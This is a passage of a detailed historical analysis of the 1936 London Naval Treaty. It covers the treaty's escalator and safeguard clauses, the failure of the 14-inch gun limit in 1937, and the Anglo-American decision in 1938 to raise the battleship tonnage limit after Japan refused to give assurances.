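| Article | Trigger | Who judges | Delay | What a party may exceed | What the other parties gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | The amount of cruiser building by any power, including a party | The party that feels threatened | None, apart from the usual four months' notice of a new ship | The ban on large cruisers, up to 10,000 tons a ship | The same right at once |
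| 24 | The party is at war | The party at war | None | Any or all of the treaty's obligations | The right to suspend obligations too, if consultation fails |
| 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires an oversized battleship, carrier or submarine | Nobody named for the fact; each party for what its security requires | Ninety days from the first notice | The limits on ship size and guns until the end of 1942, and the current year's programme | The same freedom on the same day |
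| 26 | Any other change of circumstances | The party that feels threatened | Ninety days from the first notice | The current year's building programme only | The same freedom, after giving notice |

Until 1943, Article 6 banned new cruisers that had guns above 6.1 inches or displaced more than 8,000 tons. The ban came from the talks between Chatfield and Standley in January. Britain planned at least 25 small cruisers over the next five or six years and did not want larger foreign ones to outmatch them. The British chose six years because a navy might wait out a shorter ban and then build the large type. Over six years, every navy would have to start some cruisers and would become committed to the smaller kind. Davis pointed out to Washington that a complete ban on a type amounted to a limit on numbers, in a treaty that otherwise limited only size.

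The United States wanted to be able to resume building large cruisers. Standley said that it might need them to reply to Japanese building, and Davis added in his telegram that the delegation "also had in mind excessive cruiser building by Great Britain". This explains why building by "any Power" could trigger Article 6(2). A party could use it as an escalator clause against a power outside the treaty, but also against another party whose building broke no rule. The trigger depended on the amount of building, but the treaty set no total for cruisers, so each government had to decide for itself how many were too many. In return, the right to resume building was limited to cruisers of 10,000 tons or less.

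No party seems to have used Article 6(2), though the grounds to use it existed by 1937. That July, in agreements with Britain that Hall describes, the Soviet Union obtained the right to build seven 8,000-ton cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, and Germany was to have five 10,000-ton cruisers. The treaty's parties could have started ships of either kind only by using the article. The United States disliked these exceptions but made no formal objection. In March 1938 it sought freedom from the treaty's limits only for full-sized battleships, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938).

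Article 24, the war clause, was the broadest. A party at war could use it as soon as it notified the others. The parties still at peace then had to consult about which obligations they too might suspend, and if they could not agree, each could suspend any it chose. Article 24 was also the only one of the four articles that provided for a return to the limits. When the fighting ended, the parties were to consult on a date for the suspended obligations to resume.

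Article 26 had the broadest trigger of the safeguards but allowed the smallest departure from the treaty. A party could invoke it over "any change of circumstances" not covered by the other safeguards if it believed the change materially affected its security. The article excluded building by another party within the limits, so Britain could not invoke it just because the United States had started more battleships than expected. It could invoke the article if a country outside the treaty built large numbers of ordinary ships. But the article let a party depart only from its building programme for the current year and left the limits on size and guns in place. Pierrepont Moffat noted this difference in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* in 1938, when Davis wanted to use Article 26 to allow larger battleships because he doubted that the United States could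 certify what Japan was building.

Since the treaty did not limit totals, more freedom to change its building programme mainly saved a party time. Suppose that in May a party decided it needed two more battleships that year. Under the normal rules, it would have to include them in its next annual programme, which it could not issue before January, and then wait four months, until the following May, to lay them down. Under Article 26, it could give notice in May and lay them down in August.

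Hall writes that the safeguards "appeared to offer loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through". That is fair to Article 24, but it overstates how easily a party could build an oversized battleship in peacetime. Only Article 25 lifted the size limit then, and it required an oversized foreign ship, so neither a general fear of war nor a rival's large fleet of ordinary battleships was enough. Presenting the treaty to the Senate committee in May 1936, Davis argued that its flexibility might be an advantage. He said Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and a looser one might last longer. His argument assumed that a state would rather bend a limit than abandon the treaty, which was plausible for the three signatories. But Japan had complained about its ratio, and an escape clause would not have addressed that.

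### What the parties told each other

The treaty replaced the old totals with advance notice of construction. The British had first wanted each navy to declare its building plans for several years ahead. They settled for annual declarations, which France had proposed, partly because they saw little chance that Germany or Japan would accept anything more ambitious. When the conference seemed likely to fail, Roosevelt tried to save the idea separately. On 28 February 1936 he had Hull suggest a "gentleman's agreement" under which the European powers and the United States would report every decision to lay down a ship of more than 100 tons, and could then invite Japan to do the same (Hull, 1936, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*).

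The final treaty required each party to send the others its annual programme in the first four months of the year, listing the number of ships in each category and the largest gun each would carry. At least four months before laying a keel, the party also had to supply the ship's displacement, dimensions, horsepower, speed, fuel and armament, including its torpedo tubes and the approximate number of aircraft. It had to report again when work began and when the ship was complete. The recipients had to keep all this information confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish it.

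A British battleship due to start on 1 September 1938, for example, had to appear in a programme that reached Washington and Paris by the end of April. Its detailed particulars had to arrive by 4 May. If the Admiralty then made an important change to the design, it had to report it and wait another four months. The other navies would therefore know about the ship before construction began and could plan their own ships accordingly.

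These rules gave the parties almost no information about a holdout. Only Article 18 helped, by requiring parties to report any warship their shipyards were building for an outside country. That might reveal the plans of a small navy that bought its ships abroad, but Japan built its battleships at home. The parties knew in detail what one another were building, but only an outside country's building could trigger Article 25, and for that they had to rely on rumour and intelligence.

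In May 1936, within weeks of the signing, rumours circulated in Europe and the United States that Japan was designing a giant battleship. The Japanese government promptly denied them, but it was planning the Yamato class, which Hall puts at 66,000 tons. He concludes that if even one naval power built in secret, the uncertainty would force the others to use the safeguards and make the treaty worthless. Suspicion of Japan did lead the parties to raise the battleship limit in 1938, but the treaty kept some value because they agreed on a new limit and continued to exchange information.

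### How a holdout could join

Article 31 allowed countries that had signed the 1930 treaty to accede to the new one at any time. It chiefly concerned Japan and Italy, and it followed a suggestion from Grandi, who had asked Davis in February whether the others could sign without Italy and let it join later. A country that acceded once the treaty was in force became a party immediately. It then had a month to report its building programme and the particulars of every ship it had under construction, and the existing parties had to give it the same information in return.

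This was a poor exchange for Japan. According to Hall, the only advantage it could expect from joining was access to the other navies' plans, and it valued its own secrecy more. The article also had no provision for a country that wished to join after beginning an oversized ship while the treaty was already in force. The official record, in UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom* (1936), shows that Italy acceded on 2 December 1938, five months after the original parties raised the battleship limit, and lists no accession by Japan.

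Germany and the Soviet Union could not use Article 31 because neither had signed the 1930 treaty. France had also refused to let Germany into the conference, because admitting it would imply acceptance of German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain therefore negotiated a separate agreement with each country on similar terms. Both countries were still powers "not a party to the present Treaty" under Article 25, so an oversized German or Soviet battleship could trigger the clause, as a Japanese one could.

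These negotiations delayed the treaty. The US Senate approved it on 18 May 1936 after two hours of debate, but Britain would not ratify until it had an agreement with Germany. A protocol signed with the treaty committed the three governments to consult about changing the treaty's terms if foreign building made them unsuitable in the meantime. Britain signed its agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union on 17 July 1937, and the treaty came into force on 29 July, almost seven months after the Washington treaty and the 1930 totals expired.

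## The 14-inch gun limit that lapsed in 1937

### How Article 4(2) worked

Article 4(2) of the 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty "should fail to enter into an agreement to conform to this provision" (text at NavWeaps) by the time the new treaty came into force or by 1 April 1937, whichever came first. The United States, Britain and France accepted 14 inches when they signed, so the outcome depended on Japan and Italy. They could preserve the lower limit without joining the treaty by agreeing to the gun provision alone.

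Unlike the 1930 clause and Article 25, Article 4(2) required no evidence of what any country was building. The limit would have risen even if Japan had planned no battleships and had only failed to reply. No party had to give notice, wait ninety days, or claim that it felt threatened.

The treaty fixed the higher limit in advance, so a navy could design a ship for 16-inch guns before it knew whether it could lawfully mount them. This was much harder under Article 25, where the size of any increase depended on later consultations. The change also could not be reversed without a new agreement, so Japanese acceptance in May 1937 would have come too late to restore the 14-inch limit on its own.

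The condition covered only the five Washington powers. In December 1936 the Soviet Union was asking Britain for the right to put 16-inch guns on its first two battleships. Because the Soviet Union had never signed the Washington treaty, its request could not raise the limit under Article 4(2). But a Soviet battleship with 16-inch guns would have exceeded a 14-inch limit and so could have triggered Article 25. The lower limit might not have lasted even if Japan had agreed to it.

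### The attempt to win Japan over

At first the British were willing to accept less than a binding promise. According to Bingham, Craigie spoke in early December 1936 of a "semiofficial" assurance that Japan had no plans for ships with guns above 14 inches and would notify Britain before preparing to build any. This probably would not have met Article 4(2), since Japan would have promised only to give notice before building such ships, not to refrain from building them. The British had told Yoshida, the Japanese ambassador in London, that they needed an answer by the end of the year. Bingham stressed how much the question mattered to the United States, and Craigie urged him to be patient with Japan until then.

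On 18 December, Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported the prevailing opinion among the naval attachés in Tokyo that Japan would not go back to the 14-inch gun. They thought it might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons, believing that such a ship could make existing types obsolete and give Japan qualitative equality. Grew's British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing both 16-inch and 18-inch guns. Grew advised that the only satisfactory way to learn Japan's intentions was to ask formally.

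Britain approached Japan about the 14-inch limit in January. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, described the instructions London was sending to Sir Robert Clive, its ambassador in Tokyo. Clive was to say that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, and that Japan must now decide whether to be "the only one opposing" the limit. He was also to ask the Japanese to treat the question as more political than technical, and to warn that a refusal would be hard to reconcile with their recent professions of friendship. The British went through Clive because Yoshida had failed to get a reply from his own government, which they blamed on Nagano, the admiral who had led Japan out of the London conference. Washington left the approach to Britain.

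The claim that Japan stood alone was slightly too strong. Hull's account mentions an exception for two Soviet battleships, and Italy's acceptance was conditional. *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 12 January the Italian government had promised to mount no guns larger than 14 inches on its battleships in future, provided that all the leading naval powers did the same, so Italy's promise would lapse if Japan refused.

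Clive raised the matter with the Japanese on 18 January. They replied that they opposed a qualitative limit without a quantitative one, but would consider it further and answer definitely in "a week or a little more", according to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The definite answer took almost ten weeks. The Evening Post's *14-Inch Guns* (1937) carried a London message of 20 March that Japan had already refused verbally, and a Tokyo report that the cabinet had approved the reply. The formal refusal came on 27 March, five days before the deadline, as Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, confirmed to the Commons (Hansard, 1937). When a member suggested that the treaty was now worth "practically nil", Eden disagreed and said the government did not intend to ask for a revision.

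Japan's objection had some substance. A navy that cannot match its rivals in numbers may compensate with more powerful ships, and a limit on size alone would prevent that while letting its rivals build more ships. The limit would also have preserved an existing advantage. Papers Past's *Naval Building*, which relays a dispatch from the Tokyo correspondent of The Times, reports that the Japanese press complained that Britain would keep its fleet of ships with 15-inch guns and the United States its three ships with 16-inch guns, against Japan's two. Some newspapers called the British proposal a "crafty manoeuvre" that would either trap Japan in permanent inferiority or make it bear the blame for a new naval race.

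The Tokyo newspaper Asahi Shimbun said that Japan would not take hostile measures such as mounting larger guns on new ships. This was false, since the Yamato class was to carry guns of just over 18 inches. Britain had no means of checking. On 2 June Duff Cooper told the Commons that the two countries no longer exchanged information and that Britain had made no further representations since the refusal (Hansard, 1937).

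Two days later Washington tried again, with Hull asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would still keep to 14 inches. He requested replies before 21 June because Roosevelt would soon have to choose the guns for two new battleships. A second telegram to London said the inquiry was "intended primarily for the Japanese Government", since the State Department already knew the British position. Britain, France and Italy were favourable, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit*, though Italy repeated its condition. Japan refused to limit guns without a limit on the number of battleships, and it wanted as many as Britain or the United States. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) carried a Tokyo correspondent's view that nothing had happened since March to make the Japanese navy more willing to give up "liberty and secrecy".

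### Britain's early choice

By the time Japan refused, Britain had already committed to the smaller gun. It laid down King George V and Prince of Wales, the first two ships of a new class, on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired. Both were to carry 14-inch guns, as Emanuel (1937) noted in The Spectator that February.

The Admiralty hoped to arm its next ships, those of the 1937 programme, with 16-inch guns. But heavy guns and their mountings took so long to make that it had to order them by late 1936, according to Matthew Wright's article at Navy General Board. Japanese diplomats would not say before the deadline what their government intended to do, so the Admiralty ordered three more ships of the King George V class. When Japan then refused the 14-inch limit, Britain became entitled to use a larger gun, but it could not fit one to any of the five ships of the class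 without delaying them.

When the Commons debated the treaty on 20 July, Churchill said that nine 16-inch guns would fire a broadside nearly 50 per cent heavier than nine 14-inch guns (Hansard 1937). This fits the usual rule that the weight of similar shells rises with the cube of their diameter, which gives 49 per cent. The King George V class carried ten 14-inch guns, which would reduce the advantage to about a third. Hoare, Duff Cooper's predecessor, had estimated in July 1936 that 16-inch guns would add about £300,000 to the armament of a nine-gun ship (Hansard 1936). Churchill put the cost of each battleship at £8 million or £9 million, so the larger guns would have added less than 4 per cent.

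There was also a technical case for 14 inches. Emanuel argued that the smaller gun fired fast enough to deliver almost the same weight of shell in two minutes as the larger gun. Sir Roger Keyes, a retired admiral in the Commons, pointed out that designers had to divide a ship's weight between guns, armour, speed and protection below the waterline. The smaller gun was the better choice, he said, if British 14-inch shells could pierce any armour that a 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns could carry, and British armour could keep out that ship's shells. He left it to the experts to say whether both conditions held.

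It is hard to tell how much the Admiralty believed this case and how much it was making the best of a decision it could no longer change. In March, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937) reported that Britain thought its new gun so efficient that it would keep it in the current battleships whatever Japan decided. But the orders were already months old. Wright's account of the Admiralty's hopes for the 1937 programme suggests that the Admiralty would have preferred 16 inches if it had known in time. In the July debate, its spokesman, Geoffrey Shakespeare, said that preparations were "well advanced" and that any departure from 14 inches "isn't our fault". Papers Past's *Sixteen-Inch Guns* took this as an implied admission that Britain was considering the larger gun.

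### How the United States kept both options open

The American navy designed its ships with Article 4(2) in mind. Its plan for the two North Carolina-class battleships called for twelve 14-inch guns in three turrets of four. Admiral Standley, who had helped negotiate the treaty, approved the design on condition that the navy could replace the turrets with three turrets of three 16-inch guns if the limit rose. The navy could therefore settle most of the design while it waited for Japan to decide whether to accept the 14-inch limit.

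Roosevelt hesitated even after Japan's refusal in March. He did not want the United States to be the first power to adopt the 16-inch gun for its new ships, and the June inquiry gave Japan a last chance to accept the 14-inch limit and spare him the decision. Admiral Joseph Reeves, a member of the board that advised the navy on ship design, argued for the larger gun because he expected new foreign battleships to carry thicker armour that 14-inch shells might fail to pierce. The government ordered the ships with 14-inch guns on 24 June, but on 10 July Roosevelt directed that they have 16-inch guns instead.

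The condition for the 14-inch limit had failed on 1 April without anyone acting, so the United States had nothing to invoke, although accounts of these ships often say that it "invoked" the escalator clause. On 10 July no treaty in force limited the size of American guns. The Washington limit had expired at the end of 1936, and when the new treaty took effect on 29 July its maximum was already 16 inches, so the 14-inch limit never bound anyone.

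The late change to 16-inch guns left the ships with guns more powerful than their armour could withstand, because the navy had planned the armour to resist 14-inch shells. Designers measured protection by an "immune zone", the band of ranges within which a given shell could pierce neither the side nor the deck. A shell fired from closer arrives fast and nearly level and may go through the side, while one fired from farther away falls steeply and may go through the deck. The North Carolina design was meant to protect the magazines, where the ship stored its ammunition, against 14-inch shells at ranges of about 19,000 to 30,000 yards. The safe band was narrower against the heavier 16-inch shell, and the 35,000-ton limit left little weight for thicker armour.

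Turrets can be made interchangeable, but armour has to be designed to resist one size of gun. The navy corrected the imbalance in its next class, the South Dakotas, which it designed for 16-inch guns from the start. Wright says such a ship was barely possible within 35,000 tons and required compromises elsewhere.

### The advantage of waiting

Britain and the United States had the same rights under Article 4(2), but Britain had to order its guns several months before the deadline, while the United States could still change its choice more than three months after it. Britain therefore had to commit before it knew whether the 14-inch limit would hold. The British had pressed hardest for smaller guns, largely to save money, and ended up with five new ships carrying them, while the Americans chose the larger size.

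Japan lost nothing by prolonging the uncertainty. It owed the treaty parties no information, and each week without an answer hurt whichever of them had to place orders next. Churchill complained in July that Britain had "always waited for a year or two" until others had moved ahead, and only then invoked the escalator clause. Britain now had almost the opposite problem, because it had gone first and could not wait, but his remedy still addressed it. He asked the Admiralty to build an experimental 16-inch mounting and prepare its gun factories at once, so that a later change of limit would not mean a delay of "another three years".

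An earlier deadline would also have helped. If Article 4(2) had required an answer by 1 October 1936, the Admiralty would have known the limit before it ordered guns for the 1937 ships, though the first two ships might still have been too far advanced to change. The parties instead tied the deadline to the treaty's entry into force, which they expected on 1 January 1937, and allowed three more months in case of delay, without accounting for how long it took to make a gun.

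### Whether one holdout had a veto

Article 4(2) let one government raise the limit for everyone by withholding its agreement. Japan had left the conference and had no obligations under the treaty, yet its refusal was enough to raise the limit, although every other naval power that Britain had approached had accepted it. Japan also used the clause to bargain, offering to accept a gun limit in exchange for equality in numbers of battleships. Britain and the United States rejected the offer. As an outsider, Japan was already free of the limit, so its refusal gave it no new freedom, and it now faced American ships with larger guns.

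Without the clause, though, the United States would probably not have agreed to the 14-inch limit, given Standley's warning in January 1936 about an unrestricted Japan. In July 1936 a member of the Commons cited the acting Secretary of the Navy as saying that the United States would turn to 16-inch guns if Japan stayed out (Hansard, 1936). In September Standley reportedly said that "the sky will be our limit" if Japan refused. Even in its conciliatory inquiry of June 1937, the United States offered to accept the limit only if the other principal naval powers agreed. Roosevelt's reluctance suggests that he might have accepted more risk himself, but he gave way within weeks of Japan's final answer.

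The realistic alternative was thus probably a 16-inch limit from the beginning. The clause at least gave the lower limit a chance, and it did the United States little harm beyond some mismatched armour. Britain fared worse, because the Admiralty could have ordered 16-inch guns for its 1937 ships if the treaty had allowed them in March 1936.

The parties could also have made the 14-inch limit unconditional and relied on Article 25 if Japan built a ship with bigger guns. That would have removed Japan's veto, but a party would then have needed grounds for claiming that Japan had authorised such a ship. On 20 July 1937 Duff Cooper told the Commons that "we may be fairly satisfied" Japan was constructing 16-inch guns, but admitted he had no information about exactly what it was building. The Americans would have had to rely on much the same suspicion, then wait ninety days. Under Article 4(2)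 they had to do neither, because Japan's refusal to promise to keep to 14 inches was sufficient.

The fixed figure also restrained the response, because the parties still could not exceed 16 inches without using Article 25, even though British intelligence had reported tests of an 18-inch gun. The Spectator's *The 16-inch Gun* nevertheless described the American decision as "the end of limitation in big ship armaments". The 35,000-ton limit also remained, but it was already under strain. The Liberal member Geoffrey Mander told the Commons in the July debate that, as he understood the British view, a ship with 16-inch guns would need 40,000 or 45,000 tons.

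## How the battleship tonnage limit was raised in 1938

### The notes of 5 February

On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French ambassadors in Tokyo asked the Japanese government whether it was building warships beyond the limits of the 1936 treaty. The treaty did not require them to ask. Article 25 let a party exceed the 35,000-ton battleship limit once a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, and the three governments had been hearing for some time that Japan was doing so. On 7 February Eden told the Commons that the reports were "persistent and cumulative" and concerned cruisers as well as battleships (Hansard, 1938). But the reports were unconfirmed, and the governments hoped Japan would confirm or deny them.

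The British gave Japan until 20 February to reply, because they had to publish their naval estimates and tell the other treaty powers what they meant to build. They said in advance that if Japan did not reply, or replied without the assurances they wanted, they would be "compelled to assume" that it was building or had authorised oversized ships. Britain would then resume its liberty of action in consultation with the other treaty powers, according to the extracts in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). In the closing paragraph, Britain offered talks on future limits for tonnage and guns.

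American officials described the three notes as simultaneous and parallel, not joint. *Strong Cruisers*, a set of press dispatches from that week on Papers Past, also reports that officials in Washington were convinced Japan was building or planning one or two battleships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes", and an unknown number of fast, heavily armed cruisers. The cruisers worried American naval experts more. The 43,000-ton figure was also circulating in London, where a member of the Commons put it to Eden on 7 February. Matthew Wright writes in his article at Navy General Board that the British and American navies both expected the new Japanese ships to displace at least 43,000 tons, and that Japanese diplomats had implied a figure of 40,000.

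### Japan's refusal

Japan refused on 12 February, in similar replies to all three governments. Papers Past's *Details Refused* summarises the reply and a longer statement that went with it. The Japanese government called the inquiry unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had never signed. It argued that exchanging information about ships would do nothing for disarmament unless the powers also limited the size of their fleets. If they limited only the size of each ship, it said, they would race to build more ships instead. It said it was ready to discuss disarmament at any time, provided that total tonnage came first. Japan also declined the British offer of talks on tonnage and guns, as Eden told the Commons on 14 February (Hansard).

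Japan also said in the statement that it could not disclose its plans because it was trying to protect itself with a smaller navy than Britain's or America's, while Britain was embarking on a "colossal" armament programme and the United States seemed to be following. Japan saw no logic in the British inference, announced a week earlier, that it must be planning oversized ships because it would not supply information.

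Most of this repeated what the Japanese delegation had argued at the London conference two years before. The repetition was what most discouraged American experts, according to the New York Times correspondent quoted in the same dispatches. He expected Washington to consult London and Paris largely to preserve "the appearance of a solid front", and then to exceed the limit whatever they concluded. The British were evidently worried about this too. Johnson (1938), in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported to Washington that the Foreign Office had told the American embassy on 18 February that it assumed and hoped the United States would do nothing before the governments had exchanged views.

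### How much Japan's silence proved

Japan's objection to the inference had some merit. A refusal to answer is evidence of oversized ships only if a government without them would have been more likely to answer. Japan had refused on principle to share building plans since it left the conference, so it might well have refused even if none of its new ships exceeded 35,000 tons. Suppose an observer in January put the chance of oversized ships at 50 per cent, and thought Japan would certainly refuse if it was building them and would refuse nine times out of ten if it was not. The refusal should then have raised the observer's estimate to about 53 per cent.

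Johnson reported on 1 March that the Japanese ambassador in London had called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances from Japan would remove the need to exceed the treaty limits. The Foreign Office replied tentatively that all three treaty powers would have to find the assurances acceptable. Japan would have to state that it had built no ships outside the limits, was building none and had no present intention of building any while the treaty lasted. It would also have to supply the maximum tonnage and gun calibre for each type of ship, and give due warning if its plans changed. The French representative, Roger Cambon, added that Japan should also promise not to build such ships for other countries.

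The British terms dealt with two of Japan's complaints. The ambassador asked whether Japan would receive similar information in return, and the Foreign Office saw no objection. He also asked about publicity, and it said that Parliament would have to hear that the assurances were satisfactory but need not see any figures. If Japan was building only 35,000-ton ships, it could therefore have stopped the Americans and the British from building larger ones by sending a confidential letter. It would still have had to give up its demand for limits on total tonnage first, which it had treated as a matter of principle for two years. But the British terms had made answering easier, so a continued refusal was harder to explain by principle alone.

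The Foreign Office knew that the ambassador had reported the conversation to Tokyo but expected little to come of it, and nothing did. Richard Butler, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons on 4 July that Japan had been unwilling to give any information or assurances before or during the talks among the treaty powers (Hansard).

This procedure was weak because a false answer would have served Japan better than none. The British could not check the assurances they were asking for, and Japan had already denied in 1936 that it was designing a giant battleship. If Japan had confidentially repeated the denial and supplied plausible figures, the treaty powers would have found it much harder to act. The reports about its battleships were correct, but the governments acted on them because Japan refused to contradict them.

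### Article 25 or Article 26

Neither the French nor the Americans thought the evidence was conclusive. On 1 March Cambon read out a statement that his government had been unable "to ascertain with certainty" that Japan had begun or was beginning battleships of more than 35,000 tons. He asked Britain and the United States to consider how a first departure from the limits would affect the countries that kept to them, though he said France had no wish to slow British or American rearmament. A week later Hull telegraphed his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a non-conforming ship and that invoking Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". Roosevelt had approved the telegram, which the U.S. State Department later published.

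In Washington, the navy and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, disagreed about nearly every aspect of the decision. Moffat set out their positions in early March. The navy wanted to act alone, so that no agreement with another country could limit what it built. Davis wanted to act at the same time as Britain. He argued that the two governments had questioned Japan and received its answer together, and that the United States would be "out on a limb" in relation to Japan if it now drew its own conclusion. He also thought it would be a mistake for the United States to take the lead in destroying a form of limitation it had helped create.

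The navy and Davis also disagreed about how many of the limits to abandon. The navy wanted to drop the limits on every type of ship and then tell the British that it planned to exceed them only in battleships. Davis wanted to drop them only for the types that the navy was going to build, because a general departure would make a future disarmament treaty much harder to negotiate. On both questions the American government ended up close to Davis's position. It gave notice alongside Britain and departed from the limits only for full-sized battleships. The Admiralty wanted the same. Chatfield had told the Americans on 1 March that he regarded battleships as the dominant question.

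Davis preferred Article 26, while the navy preferred Article 25. Hull shared Davis's doubts about the evidence, and he believed that Japan's refusal to supply information had "definitely affected" American security, which was the kind of harm that Article 26 covered. Japan's refusal was plain to everyone, so using Article 26 would not require anyone to certify what ships Japan was building.

Article 26 covered only the current year's building programme, but the Americans wanted larger ships. Hull seems to have tried to get around this by reading the article broadly. He wrote that he construed "depart" and "departures" to cover the qualitative limits as well as the number of ships in the current programme. His telegram names only Article 25, under which this was already clear, but its phrases about national security and the current programme belong to Article 26, so he was probably explaining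 how he read that article. Even on his reading, the freedom to depart from the limits would have lasted only a year at a time, while a battleship took several years to build and the navy wanted a whole series of them.

Article 26 had two other drawbacks. It covered only changes of circumstances that the other safeguards did not provide for, and Article 25 already provided for an oversized foreign battleship. The Americans could reply that they were acting on the refusal, not the ship, but the refusal mattered to them only because it might conceal such a ship. The refusal was also probably not much of a change. Britain and Japan had stopped exchanging information before the summer of 1937, and the Japanese had given much the same reasons when they rejected the 14-inch gun limit that March.

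Article 25, by contrast, permitted the departure the Americans had in mind, and for the life of the treaty. It depended on a fact they could not prove, but it set no standard of proof, so a party that honestly believed the reports could probably invoke it. Both articles required a wait of ninety days, so the choice between them did not affect the timetable.

Hull gave way within days. In his reply to a telegram of 12 March, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he wrote that he still thought the legal position would be "less vulnerable" under Article 26 but would not insist. He was less happy with the reasons in the British draft of the notice and offered his own. His version based the departure on Japan's refusal to supply information, which left the treaty governments "no alternative" but to accept the reports that Japan was building or had authorised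 oversized ships.

The British put it the other way round in the notice they eventually sent. As Papers Past's *Navy Strength* summarises it, the reasons were the reports themselves, "in view of" Japan's refusal to give assurances. This wording fits Article 25 better, because a foreign ship could trigger the article but a foreign government's silence could not. Hull was more candid about how weak the evidence was. In both versions, the governments used Japan's refusal to justify acting on reports they could not confirm.

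France had been the government most openly sceptical of the reports. It did not accept them, but it raised no formal objection. Its foreign minister, Paul-Boncour, said only that his government had "taken note" of the American reasons, in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador*. That ended the argument about evidence, at least among the parties.

### The notices of 31 March

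The American notice was dated 31 March. The China Mail, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave 1 April as the date of both the British and the American letters. These notices were the formal step that Article 25 required, and they started the ninety-day wait. The earlier exchanges with Japan had no place in the article's procedure, as the dates show:

| Date in 1938 | Event | Step under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
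| 5 February | Three governments question Japan | None; the article does not require an inquiry |
| 12 February | Japan refuses to answer | None, but the parties treat the refusal as supporting the reports of oversized ships |
| 31 March | The United States gives notice, together with Britain | Notice of the departure and its reasons; the ninety days begin |
| 12 April | Experts from the three governments meet in London | Consultation begins, with the aim of keeping departures to a minimum |
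| 3 May | The United States names 45,000 tons | Consultation continues |
| 29 June | The ninety days end | Each party may depart, subject to anything they have agreed |
| 30 June | The three governments sign the protocol | The agreed limit replaces the old one |

The article required each notice to give the precise extent of the departure, but neither did. The British wrote that it would depend on the consultations, and the Americans reserved their freedom without naming a size. This made the notices less useful, because the other parties could hardly negotiate a departure down to a minimum when nobody had said how large it was. But a figure given in March might have become the starting point for everyone else's designs. None of the three governments seems to have objected to the omission.

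The British notice mentioned only tonnage, while the Americans also reserved the right to mount guns of more than 16 inches, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). Hull had insisted in March on being "wholly free" to choose the calibre of American guns, and the navy had reportedly drawn up designs for an 18-inch one.

The delay gave Japan a last chance to prevent the change. At the meeting on 1 March, the British had said it would probably be best to give notice at once and use the three months for any talks with Japan, rather than wait for talks to fail first. The Times saw a "bare possibility" that something might happen in this "breathing space" to make larger ships unnecessary, according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*. This order suited the treaty powers better because they lost no time if Japan stayed silent. But it also meant that Japan would have had to give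 way after the others had publicly announced that they were abandoning the limit because of Japan.

### Washington's refusal of any ceiling

Once the notices were sent, the three governments had to decide what should replace the 35,000-ton limit. In March Hull told Kennedy to emphasise to the British that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of fixing an upper limit on size or guns, then or at any time while the treaty lasted. He warned that if anyone tried to drag out the talks, the United States might have to act alone. But he wanted the French included. When Admiralty officials suggested an informal discussion between the British and the Americans only, he replied that they should avoid the appearance of a special arrangement.

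According to a New York Times report of 14 April, held in the newspaper collection of the National Library of New Zealand, Washington did not want to commit to any limit while it knew so little about Japan's plans. If Japan was building cruisers of 16,000 to 18,000 tons, as rumoured, the United States would offset them with battleships and leave the cruiser limits unchanged. On this view, a battleship ceiling would restrict the navy's response to several threats, none of which Washington could yet measure.

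Before the end of March, Admiralty officials had already told the American naval attaché that they wanted a limit of about 42,000 tons, which they thought would give a well-balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns. They saw about 47,000 tons as the next logical limit, for a balanced ship with twelve. An FBI summary of State Department cables, published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, records these remarks. At the beginning of April, the Waikato Times' *Strength of Navies* (1938) gave the figure as 42,500 tons.

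The British wanted to stay near the bottom of this range because they were short of money and their docks could not take very wide ships. Wright, relying on the naval historian Norman Friedman, says they hoped to hold the limit to around 40,000 tons. Chatfield pointed out that the home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide, and a 45,000-ton ship built to British requirements would have been wider. Sir Stanley Goodall, the Admiralty's chief designer, thought Britain could accept 43,000 tons if the Americans pushed.

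The Americans wanted the extra weight mainly for speed. Their most recent battleships, the South Dakota class, now seemed too slow to work with the fleet, and in early 1938 the navy sketched a faster ship, at first of just over 49,000 tons. In February the New York Times reported that the Panama Canal set a practical limit of 38,000 to 40,000 tons for any battleship of strategic use to the United States, though another dispatch on the same page described a 43,000-ton ship that could pass through it. The canal restricted a ship's dimensions rather than its weight, so designers had more freedom than the first report suggested.

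These were the sizes under discussion:

| Standard displacement (tons) | What the figure represented |
|---|---|
| 35,000 | The existing limit |
| About 40,000 | The limit that Britain hoped for, according to Wright |
| About 42,000 | The limit that the Admiralty proposed to the American attaché |
| 43,000 | The most that Goodall thought Britain could accept, and the reported size of Japan's new ships |
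| 45,000 | The lowest limit that the United States would accept |
| About 47,000 | The Admiralty's next "logical" limit, for twelve 16-inch guns |
| Just over 49,000 | The first American sketches for a faster battleship |

### The case for a high limit

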